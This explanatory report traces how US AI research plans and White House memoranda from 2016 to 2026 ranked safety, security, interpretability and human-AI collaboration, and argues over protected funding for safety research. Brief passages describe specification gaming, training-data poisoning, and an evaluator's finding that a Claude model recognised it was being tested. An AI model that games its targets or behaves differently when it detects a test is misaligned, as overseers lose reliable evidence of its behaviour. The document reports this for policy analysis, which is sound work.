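# Safety, security and human-AI collaboration as priorities in national AI research strategies

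## What a national AI research strategy is and how a priority becomes money

A national AI research strategy is a document in which a government states which artificial intelligence research public money should support, and why. Strategies differ most in what they put first. Some make the safety and security of AI systems, or the way people and AI work together, an explicit priority, meaning a goal in its own right rather than one feature of other research. Others put more capable systems, wider adoption or basic science first, and expect safety to follow from good engineering.

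A national AI research strategy usually has little force by itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on the field, counts the countries that have published AI strategies but cautions that the count shows policy intent, not actual progress. In the United States, however, the U.S. Code requires a committee of federal agencies to write a strategic plan for AI with goals, priorities and metrics, and to update it at least every three years. The plan must guide agencies in supporting work on safety, security and other societal issues. The committee must also propose a coordinated AI budget each year, but the section of the law that requires the plan specifies no funding for safety, security or the other issues.

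Public money is also a small part of total AI funding. Stanford HAI puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, and federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Neither figure isolates research, so comparing them shows little beyond the difference in scale. The private figure covers investment in companies, whatever they spend it on. Grants make up nearly four-fifths of the federal total by value, and the rest includes purchases of AI systems.

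### Five kinds of research, and one project that fits them all

Capability research is meant to help AI systems do more, or do the same things faster or with fewer resources. An example would be a project to train a language model in the same skills using a tenth of the usual text.

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. One branch is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A team might look for internal signals that tend to accompany false statements, so that an operator could catch such statements before anyone relied on them.

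AI security research is meant to protect AI systems from attack and theft, and to protect others from attacks that use AI. For instance, researchers might plant corrupted examples in a model's training data, measure how few are needed to change the model's behaviour, and then build a filter that finds them.

Assurance is evidence, from testing, measurement or proof, that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. A test score becomes assurance once somebody has specified the use and decided what score is good enough for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, and its British counterpart have published a preliminary assessment of what the Chinese model Kimi K3 can do in cyberattack and defence. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, finds that CAISI has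 a working evaluation function but that there is no public record yet of how agencies use the results in purchasing or other decisions.

Human-AI collaboration research examines how people and AI systems share work, supervise each other and combine their judgments. In a typical experiment, radiologists might see the AI's opinion of a scan either from the start or only after forming their own, and the researchers would compare how many tumours the radiologists missed under each condition.

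Real projects fall under more than one heading. An example is a triage tool for a hospital emergency department, which reads a new patient's symptoms and vital signs and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. One team, on one grant, could study all of the following.

| Heading | What the team would study |
|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the tool can rank patients correctly after training on fewer past records |
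| Safety | Why it underrates some heart attacks, and how to make it signal doubt |
| Security | Whether someone who tampers with the patient record could move a patient down the queue |
| Assurance | Whether its error rate, in a trial at the hospitals that will use it, stays below a limit fixed in advance |
| Human-AI collaboration | When nurses overrule it, and how often they are right to |

Official categories leave room for choice in how to classify a project. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the yearly account of federal computing research, lists interpretability under the "security and resilience" of AI systems, although many researchers would call it safety. It lists human-AI collaboration as a focus of AI research, but a separate programme area on human interaction with computers covers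 decision-support systems, so an agency could reasonably report the triage study in either place.

Estimates of what a government spends on a research priority can depend on how applicants describe their projects. *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects*, an OECD working paper, identifies AI projects by searching project descriptions in 13 funding databases for key terms. A count of safety projects made the same way could rise after a new strategy simply because applicants had learned to use the word "safety".

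### From strategy to grant in the United States

Interpretability is a useful priority to follow through the American system because the White House has named it recently and more than once. No single budget year yet shows every step from priority to funding. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but Congress had not finished its budget by late November, so the examples of the later steps come from fiscal 2026.

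The first step in funding a priority is to get it into the strategy, which can fail if the plan omits the priority or comes out late. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a general programme of AI policy, promised a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that the Action Plan pointed to interpretability, control and robustness as priorities for the new plan. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* shows that the government had already asked the public in spring 2025 what a plan for the next three to five years should contain. Yet in August 2026, The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) said that the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, still owed an AI plan. The last update, the White House's *National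 Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), came out in May 2023, more than three years earlier.

The science office and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, then send agencies the priorities memorandum, a yearly White House letter on which research to favour in their budget requests. In the memorandum of September 2025, for fiscal 2027, the White House (2025) listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among its areas of emphasis. Ten months later the heads of the two offices, Kratsios and Vought (2026), set the priorities for fiscal 2028 in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*. Their AI list covers AI for scientific discovery, models and datasets for the sciences, and automated laboratories, but not interpretability. Priorities also change with administrations.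 "Trustworthy" AI was at the top of the August 2023 memorandum, according to Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023). Even a priority that stays on the list is only loosely binding, since Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to account for their guidance "as appropriate".

Each agency then submits its budget request to OMB, which can change it before the president sends a combined request to Congress. An agency may rank interpretability below its other duties, or present a programme it already runs as its answer to the memorandum. The administration can also propose cutting an agency's whole budget, even if it has made AI research a priority and the agency is one of the field's main funders. For fiscal 2026 it requested $2.8 billion for AI research across the participating agencies, according to the National Science and Technology Council, but only $3.9 billion for the entire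 National Science Foundation (NSF). That is well under half of NSF's 2025 funding, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump’s efforts to slash research funding*. NSF supplied nearly two-fifths of federal AI grant money in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count.

Only Congress can appropriate the money, and it often disagrees with the president. The House passed the fiscal 2026 science bills on 8 January 2026 and the Senate on 15 January, more than three months into the year they were to fund, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). The package gave NSF $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses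 CAISI. Up to $10 million of that could go to expanding CAISI. Congress can give an agency large sums like these without any instruction about interpretability, leaving the agency to decide how much to spend on it.

Congress can also reject a goal altogether. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body of outside experts, urged the government to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the actual figure for fiscal 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion.

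Delays in passing spending bills also hold back a strategy, especially its newest priorities. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 24 November 2026, reports that the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills for fiscal 2027 and the Senate had passed none. A stopgap law was holding spending near the previous year's level until 11 December. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that under an extended stopgap most programmes would continue at the old rate, while new ones generally could not start without a specific exception. If an agency needed a new programme to act on the 2025 memorandum's line about interpretability, it would generally have to wait.

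After an appropriation is signed, OMB must release the money before an agency can spend it. An administration can try to withhold money at this stage. Akin describes a dispute over the "pocket rescission", a practice in which the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress has acted. The Democrats in line to lead the two appropriations committees regard the practice as illegal. MeriTalk reports that, under the fiscal 2026 deal, agencies need congressional approval before they shift funds to create or eliminate a programme, or cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5%.

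Once an agency has money, its staff write a call for proposals, a public notice of what the agency will fund and on what terms. A call for interpretability alone reserves the money for that subject, whereas under a broader call for "trustworthy computing", interpretability has to compete with privacy, software verification and other subjects. The agency may also issue no call. Riddle (2026), in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that restored funding does not necessarily bring back the programmes that agencies had cut, and that many staff at one NASA centre had already left.

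Researchers then apply, outside experts score the applications, and the agency chooses. A priority can fail at this stage if there are too few good applications or if reviewers prefer other work. Kratsios and Vought argue that review panels that work by consensus lean towards incremental advances. If they are right, a young field such as interpretability starts at a disadvantage. Stanford HAI puts the average federal AI grant at about $710,000, so spending $100 million on a priority would take about 140 grants, each decided separately.

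The Wilson Center's audit shows the same pattern across the whole Action Plan. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Nine were in progress, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. Progress was strongest where a department could comply by issuing a document, and weaker where the work needed appropriations or sustained cooperation between agencies. Parliamentary systems generally turn priorities into funding more directly, because the government that writes the strategy usually has the votes to pass the budget, though calls for proposals and expert review can still weaken a priority.

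### Four ways to favour an area

Naming an area in the strategy is the simplest way to favour it. Applicants then know what to propose, and agency staff have a reason to fund it. Naming is also the easiest form of support to undo. Interpretability, for example, was among the AI priorities in the 2025 memorandum but not in the 2026 one.

A protected share is the part of a research budget that an agency may spend only on a named area. If Congress reserved a tenth of a $2.8 billion AI budget for safety research, agencies would have to spend $280 million on it whatever the next memorandum contained. The words "at least" would set a minimum, but the reported provision for CAISI uses "up to", which sets a maximum, so NIST could comply while spending much less. A cut to the total budget would also reduce the protected amount. Someone also has to decide what counts as safety research. This was already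 a problem with the triage tool, and a safety quota would give its developers a strong reason to describe the whole project as safety research.

Founding an institute gives a research area its own staff and budget line. An AI security institute (some countries say "safety institute") is a government body, such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute, that tests advanced AI models and does or funds research on their risks. The US law that requires the strategic plan also provides for a network of AI research institutes. An institute can keep specialists together from one budget to the next better than a series of separate grants can. But other funders may come to regard the subject as the institute's job and drop it from their own calls for proposals.

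Conditions on all grants work differently, because they also apply to projects whose main purpose is something else. The Wilson Center notes that covered recipients of US federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that attest to screening orders for danger. A comparable rule for AI might require every funded team to test its system against common attacks before releasing it. Such a rule needs no separate research budget, though each project must spend staff time on it. But a funder can only require tests that already exist. In a young field, where some good tests have yet to be invented, someone still has to fund the research to develop them.

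## How the United States plan has ranked safety and human-AI collaboration since 2016

The United States published national AI research plans in 2016, 2019 and 2023. In all three, human-AI collaboration is Strategy 2 and the safety and security of AI systems is Strategy 4. Since 2025 the government has set its research priorities in shorter documents. Of four such documents issued between September 2025 and August 2026, three include interpretability and the protection of AI systems against attack, but only one includes human-AI collaboration.

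The strategy numbers are a weak guide to priority. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of 2016 set objectives and left each agency to pursue them within its own mission and budget. An agency could spend most of its AI money on Strategy 6 without departing from the plan. The research requested in each version of the plan, and the subjects omitted from later versions, are better evidence of what officials wanted.

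### What the 2016 plan asked for

The council aimed federal money at work that companies were unlikely to do. It expected industry to keep investing more in AI, but thought some important research would still be underfunded because its benefits would reach many people who had not paid for it, which economists call the public-goods problem. The council's examples included long-term research and uses of AI outside consumer markets, such as public health and criminal justice.

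Under Strategy 2, the National Science and Technology Council predicted that most AI systems would work with people rather than replace them. It expected fully autonomous systems to suit places such as the deep sea and outer space, but it expected people and machines to do best together in disaster recovery or medical diagnosis, because their strengths complement each other. Most existing methods for combining the two worked only in one setting, on one platform and for one goal. The council wanted more general methods, but acknowledged that a tool built for a single problem might solve it better.

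The plan described three ways to divide work between people and AI systems. An AI system can work alongside a person, for instance by recalling information. It can step in when a person has too much to attend to, as a ground-proximity warning does in an aircraft cockpit. Or it can replace the person in tasks that people do badly, such as reacting within moments in a nuclear reactor's control room. In each case, poor design could lead people to trust the system too little or too much. The council borrowed four remedies from engineering psychology: make the controls intuitive, keep operators informed of what the system is doing, train them repeatedly (including on how the system tends to fail), and let them decide whether to use it.

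The research agenda that followed was largely about the machine. The council wanted systems that could infer a user's goals, interrupt only when necessary, fetch information before being asked, and recognise emotions. Much of this would count as capability research, because a system that can infer its user's intentions can do more than one that cannot, whether or not anyone has studied how well the user and system perform together.

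In Strategy 4, the council wrote that before AI systems came into widespread use, the country needed assurance that they would operate safely and securely, in a controlled and well-understood way.

### What the 2019 and 2023 updates changed

The first Trump administration revised the plan in 2019. According to MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs*, the revision kept all seven areas from 2016 and added an eighth, on partnerships between government and the private sector. Strategy 2 called for systems that "complement and augment human capabilities" and gave more attention to the future of employment, according to Digital Watch's *USA updates National AI Research and Development Plan*.

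A Republican administration endorsed both human-AI collaboration and AI safety in *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), from the National Science and Technology Council. Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, signed the plan's covering letter. He is also one of the two officials who signed the research priorities memorandum of July 2026, which includes neither aim. A change of party in the White House therefore cannot be the whole reason why the memorandum omits them.

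The Biden administration began its own revision of the plan in February 2022 by asking for public comments. Most of the more than 60 comments it received dealt with the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI (Strategy 3) or with safety and security. The White House nevertheless judged the existing strategies broadly valid and kept them in the same order. It added a ninth, on international research collaboration, and put the word "responsible" into the title of Strategy 1, but it made larger changes to the content of the strategies.

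Strategy 2 shifted its focus from dividing tasks between people and AI to building teams of both. The White House repeated the three roles from 2016 but argued that research had to go beyond them, towards machines that could anticipate their human partners' abilities and intentions. It acknowledged that, although researchers have long studied human teams, it was unclear whether their findings would apply to teams that include an AI system. The White House still held that people and AI together do best at many tasks, but it now described making a team significantly better as a "grand multidisciplinary challenge".

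It therefore called for much more measurement than the council had in 2016. It asked researchers to build models to predict which combinations of people, machines and interfaces would work, run controlled experiments with a system's intended users, and record failures so that others could replicate and study them. It also asked them to study effects beyond speed and accuracy, such as whether people kept their skills and were satisfied with their jobs.

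In Strategy 2, the White House wrote that early research had shown that putting a "human in the loop" (a person who checks or approves what the system does) is not a universally effective way to catch errors. It can also make a system look sturdier or fairer than it is. If an agency relies on human checks as its safeguard, then research on when those checks work is also safety research. Strategy 4 also connected safety with human-AI collaboration by calling for more research on safe interaction between people and machines.

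In Strategy 4, the White House distinguished safety from security, which the 2016 summary had not done. Safety meant preventing a system from producing new harm, and security meant monitoring the system's integrity. The central research question was how much testing is enough before deploying a system whose behaviour varies from one run to the next, or which nobody can fully explain. In 2016 the council had wanted assurance before AI was widely used. By 2023 the White House described AI as "ubiquitous in modern life", but how much testing that assurance required was still unresolved.

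On safety, the strategy covered formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program stays within set limits, and ways to test large systems that combine many AI and conventional parts. It also proposed giving more researchers access to the largest models, since only a few organisations could afford to build them. On security, it covered poisoned training data, other attacks on AI systems, and weaknesses in the small set of software tools that most developers share. It also recommended research to improve red teaming, in which trusted people attack a system to find its flaws.

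Strategy 4 covered long-term risks in a single paragraph. These included existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task the target was meant to measure. For example, a triage tool could learn to rate hard cases as minor if its developers rewarded it for short waiting times. The White House said only that such risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

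Strategy 4 is also the shortest of the nine, with two pages and two lines of effort, the plan's term for subdivisions of a strategy. Strategy 2 has three pages and five lines, while Strategy 1, on fundamental research, has six pages and ten lines, including separate ones for robots and hardware. Page counts are a crude measure, especially as safety comes up elsewhere in the plan. Strategy 1 treats investment in assurance and trust as particularly important, and Strategy 6 covers standards for auditing AI systems. Even so, agency officials looking for detailed projects to fund would have found far more under Strategy 1.

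The 2023 plan discusses interpretability under more than one strategy, most fully in Strategy 3, on ethics and society. There the White House used the word to mean that users can make sense of a system's behaviour in the setting where they encounter it, and argued that achieving this would take research into communication as well as computing. Strategy 4 mentions interpretability only as something that may reduce accuracy. After 2025, officials used the word alongside "control" and "security", which suggests a more technical meaning, closer to the study of a model's internal workings.

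### The shorter documents since 2025

The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan promised a successor to the national AI research plan, with interpretability, control and robustness among its priorities. Before that successor existed, agencies had to use memoranda and other documents to guide their budgets and programmes.

The White House memorandum of September 2025 emphasized four areas of fundamental AI research. Two were about capability: new architectures, and techniques that need less data or perform better. The other two were the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems and their robustness, resilience and security against attack. The memorandum did not define these terms, but in common use, controllability is the operators' ability to stop or correct a system, and steerability is their ability to direct its behavior. The memorandum listed better methods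 for evaluating AI, including its reliability and accuracy, as an additional priority below these four.

The memorandum's paragraph on AI does not mention human-AI collaboration. Its applied priorities include autonomous robots, drones and self-driving cars. In the section on military capabilities, the White House wanted AI-enabled intelligence gathering to improve decisions and situational awareness. People would have to use the AI's output, but the passage does not call for research on how well they use it.

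The old plan survives most fully in the computing research supplement that the National Science and Technology Council published in May 2026. The supplement accompanies a budget request that went to Congress a year earlier, but it cites a presidential memorandum of December 2025, so at least some of its descriptions are newer than the request. Its six focus areas for AI research follow the order of the 2023 strategies but skip some of them.

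| Strategy in the 2023 plan | Nearest match in the May 2026 supplement |
|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental and responsible AI research | Targeted, high-impact investments in next-generation AI research |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Human-AI collaboration "to enhance U.S. productivity" |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | No area of its own |
| 4. Safety and security of AI systems | Security and resilience of AI systems |
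| 5. Shared datasets and test environments | Datasets, testbeds and training resources |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation frameworks |
| 7. Research workforce | Outside the AI list, in a programme area on education and workforce |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | Partnerships to accelerate US competitiveness |
| 9. International collaboration | Part of the partnerships area |

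Some descriptions also keep the earlier wording. Both documents illustrate fundamental research with "perception, representation, learning, and reasoning", though the supplement adds "planning". Officials apparently edited the older text rather than starting again, so their deletions and additions mean more than they would in a new document.

Human-AI collaboration still came directly after fundamental research, but its purpose narrowed. The National Science and Technology Council now wanted systems that improve human decisions, raise workers' productivity and make operations more effective in warfighting, homeland security and critical infrastructure. The paragraph on collaboration no longer mentioned skill retention, job satisfaction or the limits of human oversight. It now included some of what used to belong to ethics, since it also covered free speech, American values and the mitigation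 of "AI technology risks".

Five departments and agencies, including the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, also report research in the separate programme area on human interaction with computers. The 2023 plan's doubts about whether human-AI teams perform well appear in neither that area's description nor the description under AI.

The heading that descends from Strategy 4 uses "resilience" instead of "safety". The aim in its description is "secure, dependable, and resilient" systems, and "dependable" had been in the summary of Strategy 4 since 2016. Interpretability, controllability and steerability are listed first among the examples of research. The council also added work against cyberattacks that use AI. In 2023, Strategy 4 had concentrated on attacks against AI systems, and the plan had covered malicious uses such as deepfakes under ethics. The word "safety" still appears elsewhere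 in the supplement, as a heading for research on machinery that senses and acts on the physical world.

Two months later the priorities memorandum for fiscal 2028 left both aims out. Kratsios and Vought made the Genesis Mission the central AI task for agencies. This programme aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. They wanted agencies to avoid putting federal money into kinds of AI research that already attract plenty of private capital. The second half of the memorandum covers how agencies should fund science, through longer grants, prizes, faster applications and studies of which funding methods work. It also leaves out AI safety, interpretability, the robustness of AI systems and human-AI collaboration.

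An agency that wanted to support such work could still use parts of the memorandum to justify it. Kratsios and Vought asked for fundamental research on the mathematics of control and on measuring uncertainty, both of which safety researchers use, and for general-purpose robots that operate reliably in the real world. They also told agencies to map unsolved problems against existing grants and look for neglected gaps. An agency might well decide that interpretability is one of those gaps, though the memorandum does not direct it to.

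A yearly memorandum covers only selected priorities, so an omission from it means less than an omission from a long-term plan. The fair comparison is with the 2025 memorandum, which had a similar purpose. Two of its four areas of emphasis in fundamental AI research were control and security. By that standard, the government lowered the priority of interpretability and security research between September 2025 and July 2026. The 2025 memorandum had already dropped human-AI collaboration from its AI paragraph.

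The July memorandum also differs from the 2023 plan on how people and AI should divide scientific work. In 2023 the White House gave scientific discovery as an example of work that people and AI systems do best together. Kratsios and Vought asked for laboratories in which AI systems generate hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and begin again. They wanted AI to serve as a new instrument of discovery, "not merely as a tool to augment existing capabilities". The 2023 plan had also welcomed autonomous laboratories, under Strategy 1, but the memorandum has no counterpart to the research programme that the plan paired with them, which covered oversight, handing control back and forth, and keeping people alert enough to step in.

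In August, interpretability and security appeared again, in an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The appendix updates the science office's list of critical and emerging technologies, meaning those that are or may become critically important to national security. The list has 14 areas in alphabetical order. One of them, "AI and autonomy", has 12 subfields, including "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security". Another subfield is a way to identify and authenticate autonomous agents, which would let a system check what it is dealing with before acting on a request.

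Human-AI teaming is not among the 12, although "Autonomous command and control" is. The closest entries in the appendix are brain-computer interfaces, listed under computing, and neurotechnologies, listed under biotechnology. Both concern physical links between a person and a machine, and neither would obviously cover a study of how an intelligence analyst should weigh an AI system's advice.

The White House stated that the subfields in the appendix illustrate each area and are not meant to be comprehensive. Human-AI teaming is therefore not excluded just because it is unlisted, and listing interpretability guarantees little support for it. Agencies are to keep a "dedicated focus" on leadership in each of the 14 areas, but an agency that funded only drone swarms and foundation models could reasonably say that it had met that requirement for AI.

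The August strategy is also narrower in purpose than the July memorandum. The White House describes the two as consistent, with the memorandum setting budget priorities across research and the strategy guiding work that supports national security. Together, they move interpretability from the general research agenda to the security agenda. A defence research agency can cite the August list when it asks for money, but a civilian agency that funds university computer scientists has a weaker claim than it had under the 2025 memorandum, unless it can present the work as contributing to national security.

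### Changes of wording and changes of content

The change from "safety" to "control", "robustness" and "resilience" is partly a change of vocabulary, because the same experiments could fit under different headings in successive texts. Suppose a team wants to find out why a model meets its numerical target while failing at the task. The 2023 plan would have supported this project under Strategy 4, as specification gaming. The team could have proposed it as research on controllability or steerability in September 2025, and under security and resilience in May 2026. The July 2026 memorandum has no heading for it, although the team might attach it to an AI system for science. In August it would fit under "Interpretability and control".

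Research on attacks against AI systems also remained a priority, with even less change in wording. Data poisoning in the 2023 plan and "model manipulation" in the May 2026 supplement largely overlap, and "adversarial" appears in both documents, as well as in the September 2025 memorandum and the August strategy. Evaluation remained too, but its stated purpose changed. In the supplement, the National Science and Technology Council wants standards and tests so that AI technologies are "widely adopted, effective, and aligned with national priorities". The White House had already warned in 2023 that doubts about safety and security would hold adoption back, but at that time testing also had to determine whether a system was safe enough to deploy.

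Human-AI collaboration does worse on the same check. A study of when nurses overrule a triage tool, and how often they are right to, matched Strategy 2 closely in 2023. It had no obvious place among the AI priorities of September 2025. In May 2026 it would have fitted if the team stressed better decisions and productivity. Neither the July memorandum nor the August list gives human-AI collaboration a heading, and no other term replaced it, so the content itself was lost. The supplement is the exception, but it reports what agencies already fund or have asked to fund, so it is weaker evidence of where the administration wants them to go next.

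The treatment of long-term risk changed as well. In 2023 the White House treated artificial general intelligence as a possible source of existential risk that needed more study. In the August 2026 strategy, it wrote that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The proposed response is for the United States to lead in the technology, so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not catch it by surprise. An agency that followed the 2023 text would fund research on how an advanced system might fail or escape control, while one that followed the 2026 passage would have a reason to build such a system before a rival does. The two responses are compatible, and the strategy's appendix includes control, but the strategy does not connect control to general intelligence.

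Ethics and societal effects lost the most priority. They had their own strategy, Strategy 3, from 2016 to 2023, and a large share of the public comments on the 2023 update concerned them. The supplement mentions them only in a few phrases within other areas. Some safety work also lost priority, because the 2023 plan had placed harmful bias, explanation to users and the study of malicious use under Strategy 3. The later documents cover explanation at most as part of interpretability, and malicious use mainly as cyberattack. Harmful bias is not among the supplement's AI focus areas.

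Whether these changes last depends partly on the research plan that the science office still had to publish as of August 2026. The White House has also promised more detailed strategies or plans for the technologies in its appendix, which would include AI. An AI plan of this kind would be written for national security, and could develop "Interpretability and control" into a full programme without addressing human-AI collaboration in hospitals, schools or offices. The research plan has a broader scope, and all three earlier versions made human-AI collaboration a separate strategy.

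## The case for giving safety and security research a protected share

Interpretability dropped off the White House's list of priorities within a year, and a safety programme that needs five years to produce results may not survive such a change. This is a practical reason to reserve money for safety research as well as name it in a strategy. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House by experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports much of the same research without naming a share. So does the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, which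 a second conference revised in 2026.

Advocates make five main arguments. Most of them support public spending on safety and security research, but a reader could accept all five and still doubt that this spending needs a legal minimum.

### A test that no company pays for

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because it is a public good, like a stable climate. One person's use of a public good leaves no less of it for others, and its provider cannot keep anyone from using it. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, and it can also wait for others to pay, which economists call free riding. The argument fits a published method for testing models better than it fits a company's work on its own product, since customers may pay more for a safer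 product.

Suppose a method for detecting hidden dangerous skills in a model costs 10 to develop and is worth 6 to each of ten developers. A developer that paid for it alone would lose 4, so none would do so. Yet the method would be worth 60 to the ten together, 50 more than it costs.

| Who pays | Net gain to each developer that pays | Net gain to each developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
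| One developer pays 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Two developers pay 5 each | 1 | 6 |
| All ten pay 1 each | 5 | – |

Any two developers could split the cost and both still gain. But each would rather be one of the eight that pay nothing and gain 6, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay. A government can solve this problem by charging every developer 1 and commissioning the method itself.

The example so far counts only the developers. If the method cost 80 instead of 10, their combined gain of 60 would no longer cover the cost, and they would turn the project down even if they pooled their money perfectly. But if the method would also spare the public harm worth 40, the total benefit would be 100 and the work would still be worth doing. The case for public money is clearest in situations like this, where much of the benefit goes to people outside the industry.

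The argument fails if one developer would gain enough to pay the full cost itself. If the largest company valued the original method at 12, it would spend the 10 for a net gain of 2, and the other nine would get the method for free. Blomquist and colleagues discuss a similar case among countries, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that have the resources and incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. The argument also fails if developers pool their funds, which is easier for three companies that deal with each other every week than for thirty that do not.

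A company might also keep the method secret and sell access. If it charged each of the other nine developers 2, it would collect 18 and could still use the method itself, so it would have a good reason to invent it. Economists call such a method a club good because its owner can exclude people who do not pay. But a small developer or a university might go without a method that would cost almost nothing to share, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether it worked.

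Even when the argument holds, companies may still do some safety research. Suppose a crude version of the method costs 4 and is worth 5 to each developer. Any one of them would pay for it, for a net gain of 1. Improving it to the full version would cost another 6 and be worth another 1 to each developer, or 10 in total. No developer would spend 6 to get 1 back, so the improvement would still be worth public money even though companies were already publishing safety research. These numbers are invented, and it would take evidence to show whether real companies stop at the crude version.

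The 2016 plan applied the same reasoning to basic research of many kinds. The reasoning therefore shows that governments should pay for some safety research, but a protected share is justified only if safety would otherwise lose out to other subjects within a public AI budget. The removal of interpretability from the 2026 memorandum is some evidence that it could.

### Starting before the systems exist

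Developers can often make an AI system more capable by training a bigger model with more computing power. In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and 24 co-authors argue that this approach does not solve safety problems and that these problems are unlikely to disappear as systems improve. Some may need conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody knows whether those will come in time. The researchers ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, and conclude that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

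Suppose a reliable method for identifying a model's goals will take eight years to develop, and the systems that need it will arrive in six. If a government starts the research now, the method will be ready two years after those systems arrive. Waiting until they arrive would extend that delay to eight years. A larger budget at that point would recover only part of the lost time, because new researchers need training and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

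CNAS made a related argument that does not require a confident forecast. Research that anticipates rapid progress has its greatest effect if AI proves most transformative. If progress stalls, the government has spent money on studies it did not urgently need, but if progress continues, the studies are worth far more than they cost. Funding this research is like buying insurance, except that the research may find nothing even when it is needed.

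Early work can also focus on the wrong systems, since a method that suits today's language models may be useless for a different design. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus acknowledges this difficulty, citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments. Early measures against a risk can turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but people who wait for clear evidence may neglect the risk altogether. This favours dividing early funding among several approaches and including work that would help with many kinds of system, such as better ways to measure what a model can do.

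The time argument also applies to some problems more than others. The 2026 contributors wrote that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, which is probably too soon for a programme that begins with a call for proposals. A protected share of ordinary grants would suit the eight-year problem, while an institute that already has staff and equipment could start work on the tests immediately.

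### Testers who do not work for the developer

A developer that tests its own model usually also wants to release it. Bengio and colleagues would require developers to submit structured arguments that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Governments would set the limits and employ experts and outside auditors to check the arguments. From the start of development, the auditors would need to be able to examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities.

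Such a system needs people who understand the most advanced models but do not depend on the companies that make them. Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could build this expertise quickly. Publicly funded research would help, because a scientist who has spent years studying models in a university or public laboratory can judge a developer's claims without having worked for that developer.

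CNAS wrote that federal research can bring neutrality, continuity and access to classified information to evaluation. The access can matter as much as the neutrality, because an evaluator may need secret details of a weapon to tell whether a model's instructions for building it would work, and a private testing firm could not easily get those details.

An independent tester also needs tests that work. The 2026 Singapore contributors describe how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour and goals match what its makers intended. Neutrality would not have solved that problem, so evaluators need research on tests that a model cannot recognise. They also need research on ways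 to examine a model without either side exposing its secrets. In one arrangement, the evaluator could not copy the model and the developer could not see which tests the evaluator ran.

The independence argument supports a public institute more directly than it supports reserving a percentage of research grants. A legislature could also fund independent testing without using the research budget, by charging developers a fee and giving the money to testers the developers did not choose. Public funding does not guarantee neutrality either. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world has an interest in good test results, so a public tester needs legal independence and a budget that ministers cannot quickly cut.

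### Whether buyers are waiting for assurance

Advocates also address people who mainly want wider use of AI. CNAS argued that officials cannot see why advanced systems produce the answers they do, which creates operational risks and hinders adoption across the public sector. The *Singapore Consensus* called for safety research that would help people "embrace AI with confidence" and leave as much room as possible for innovation while avoiding a public backlash. In 2026, the second edition went further and described doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It cited nuclear energy and the space shuttle as technologies that a few prominent accidents had set back.

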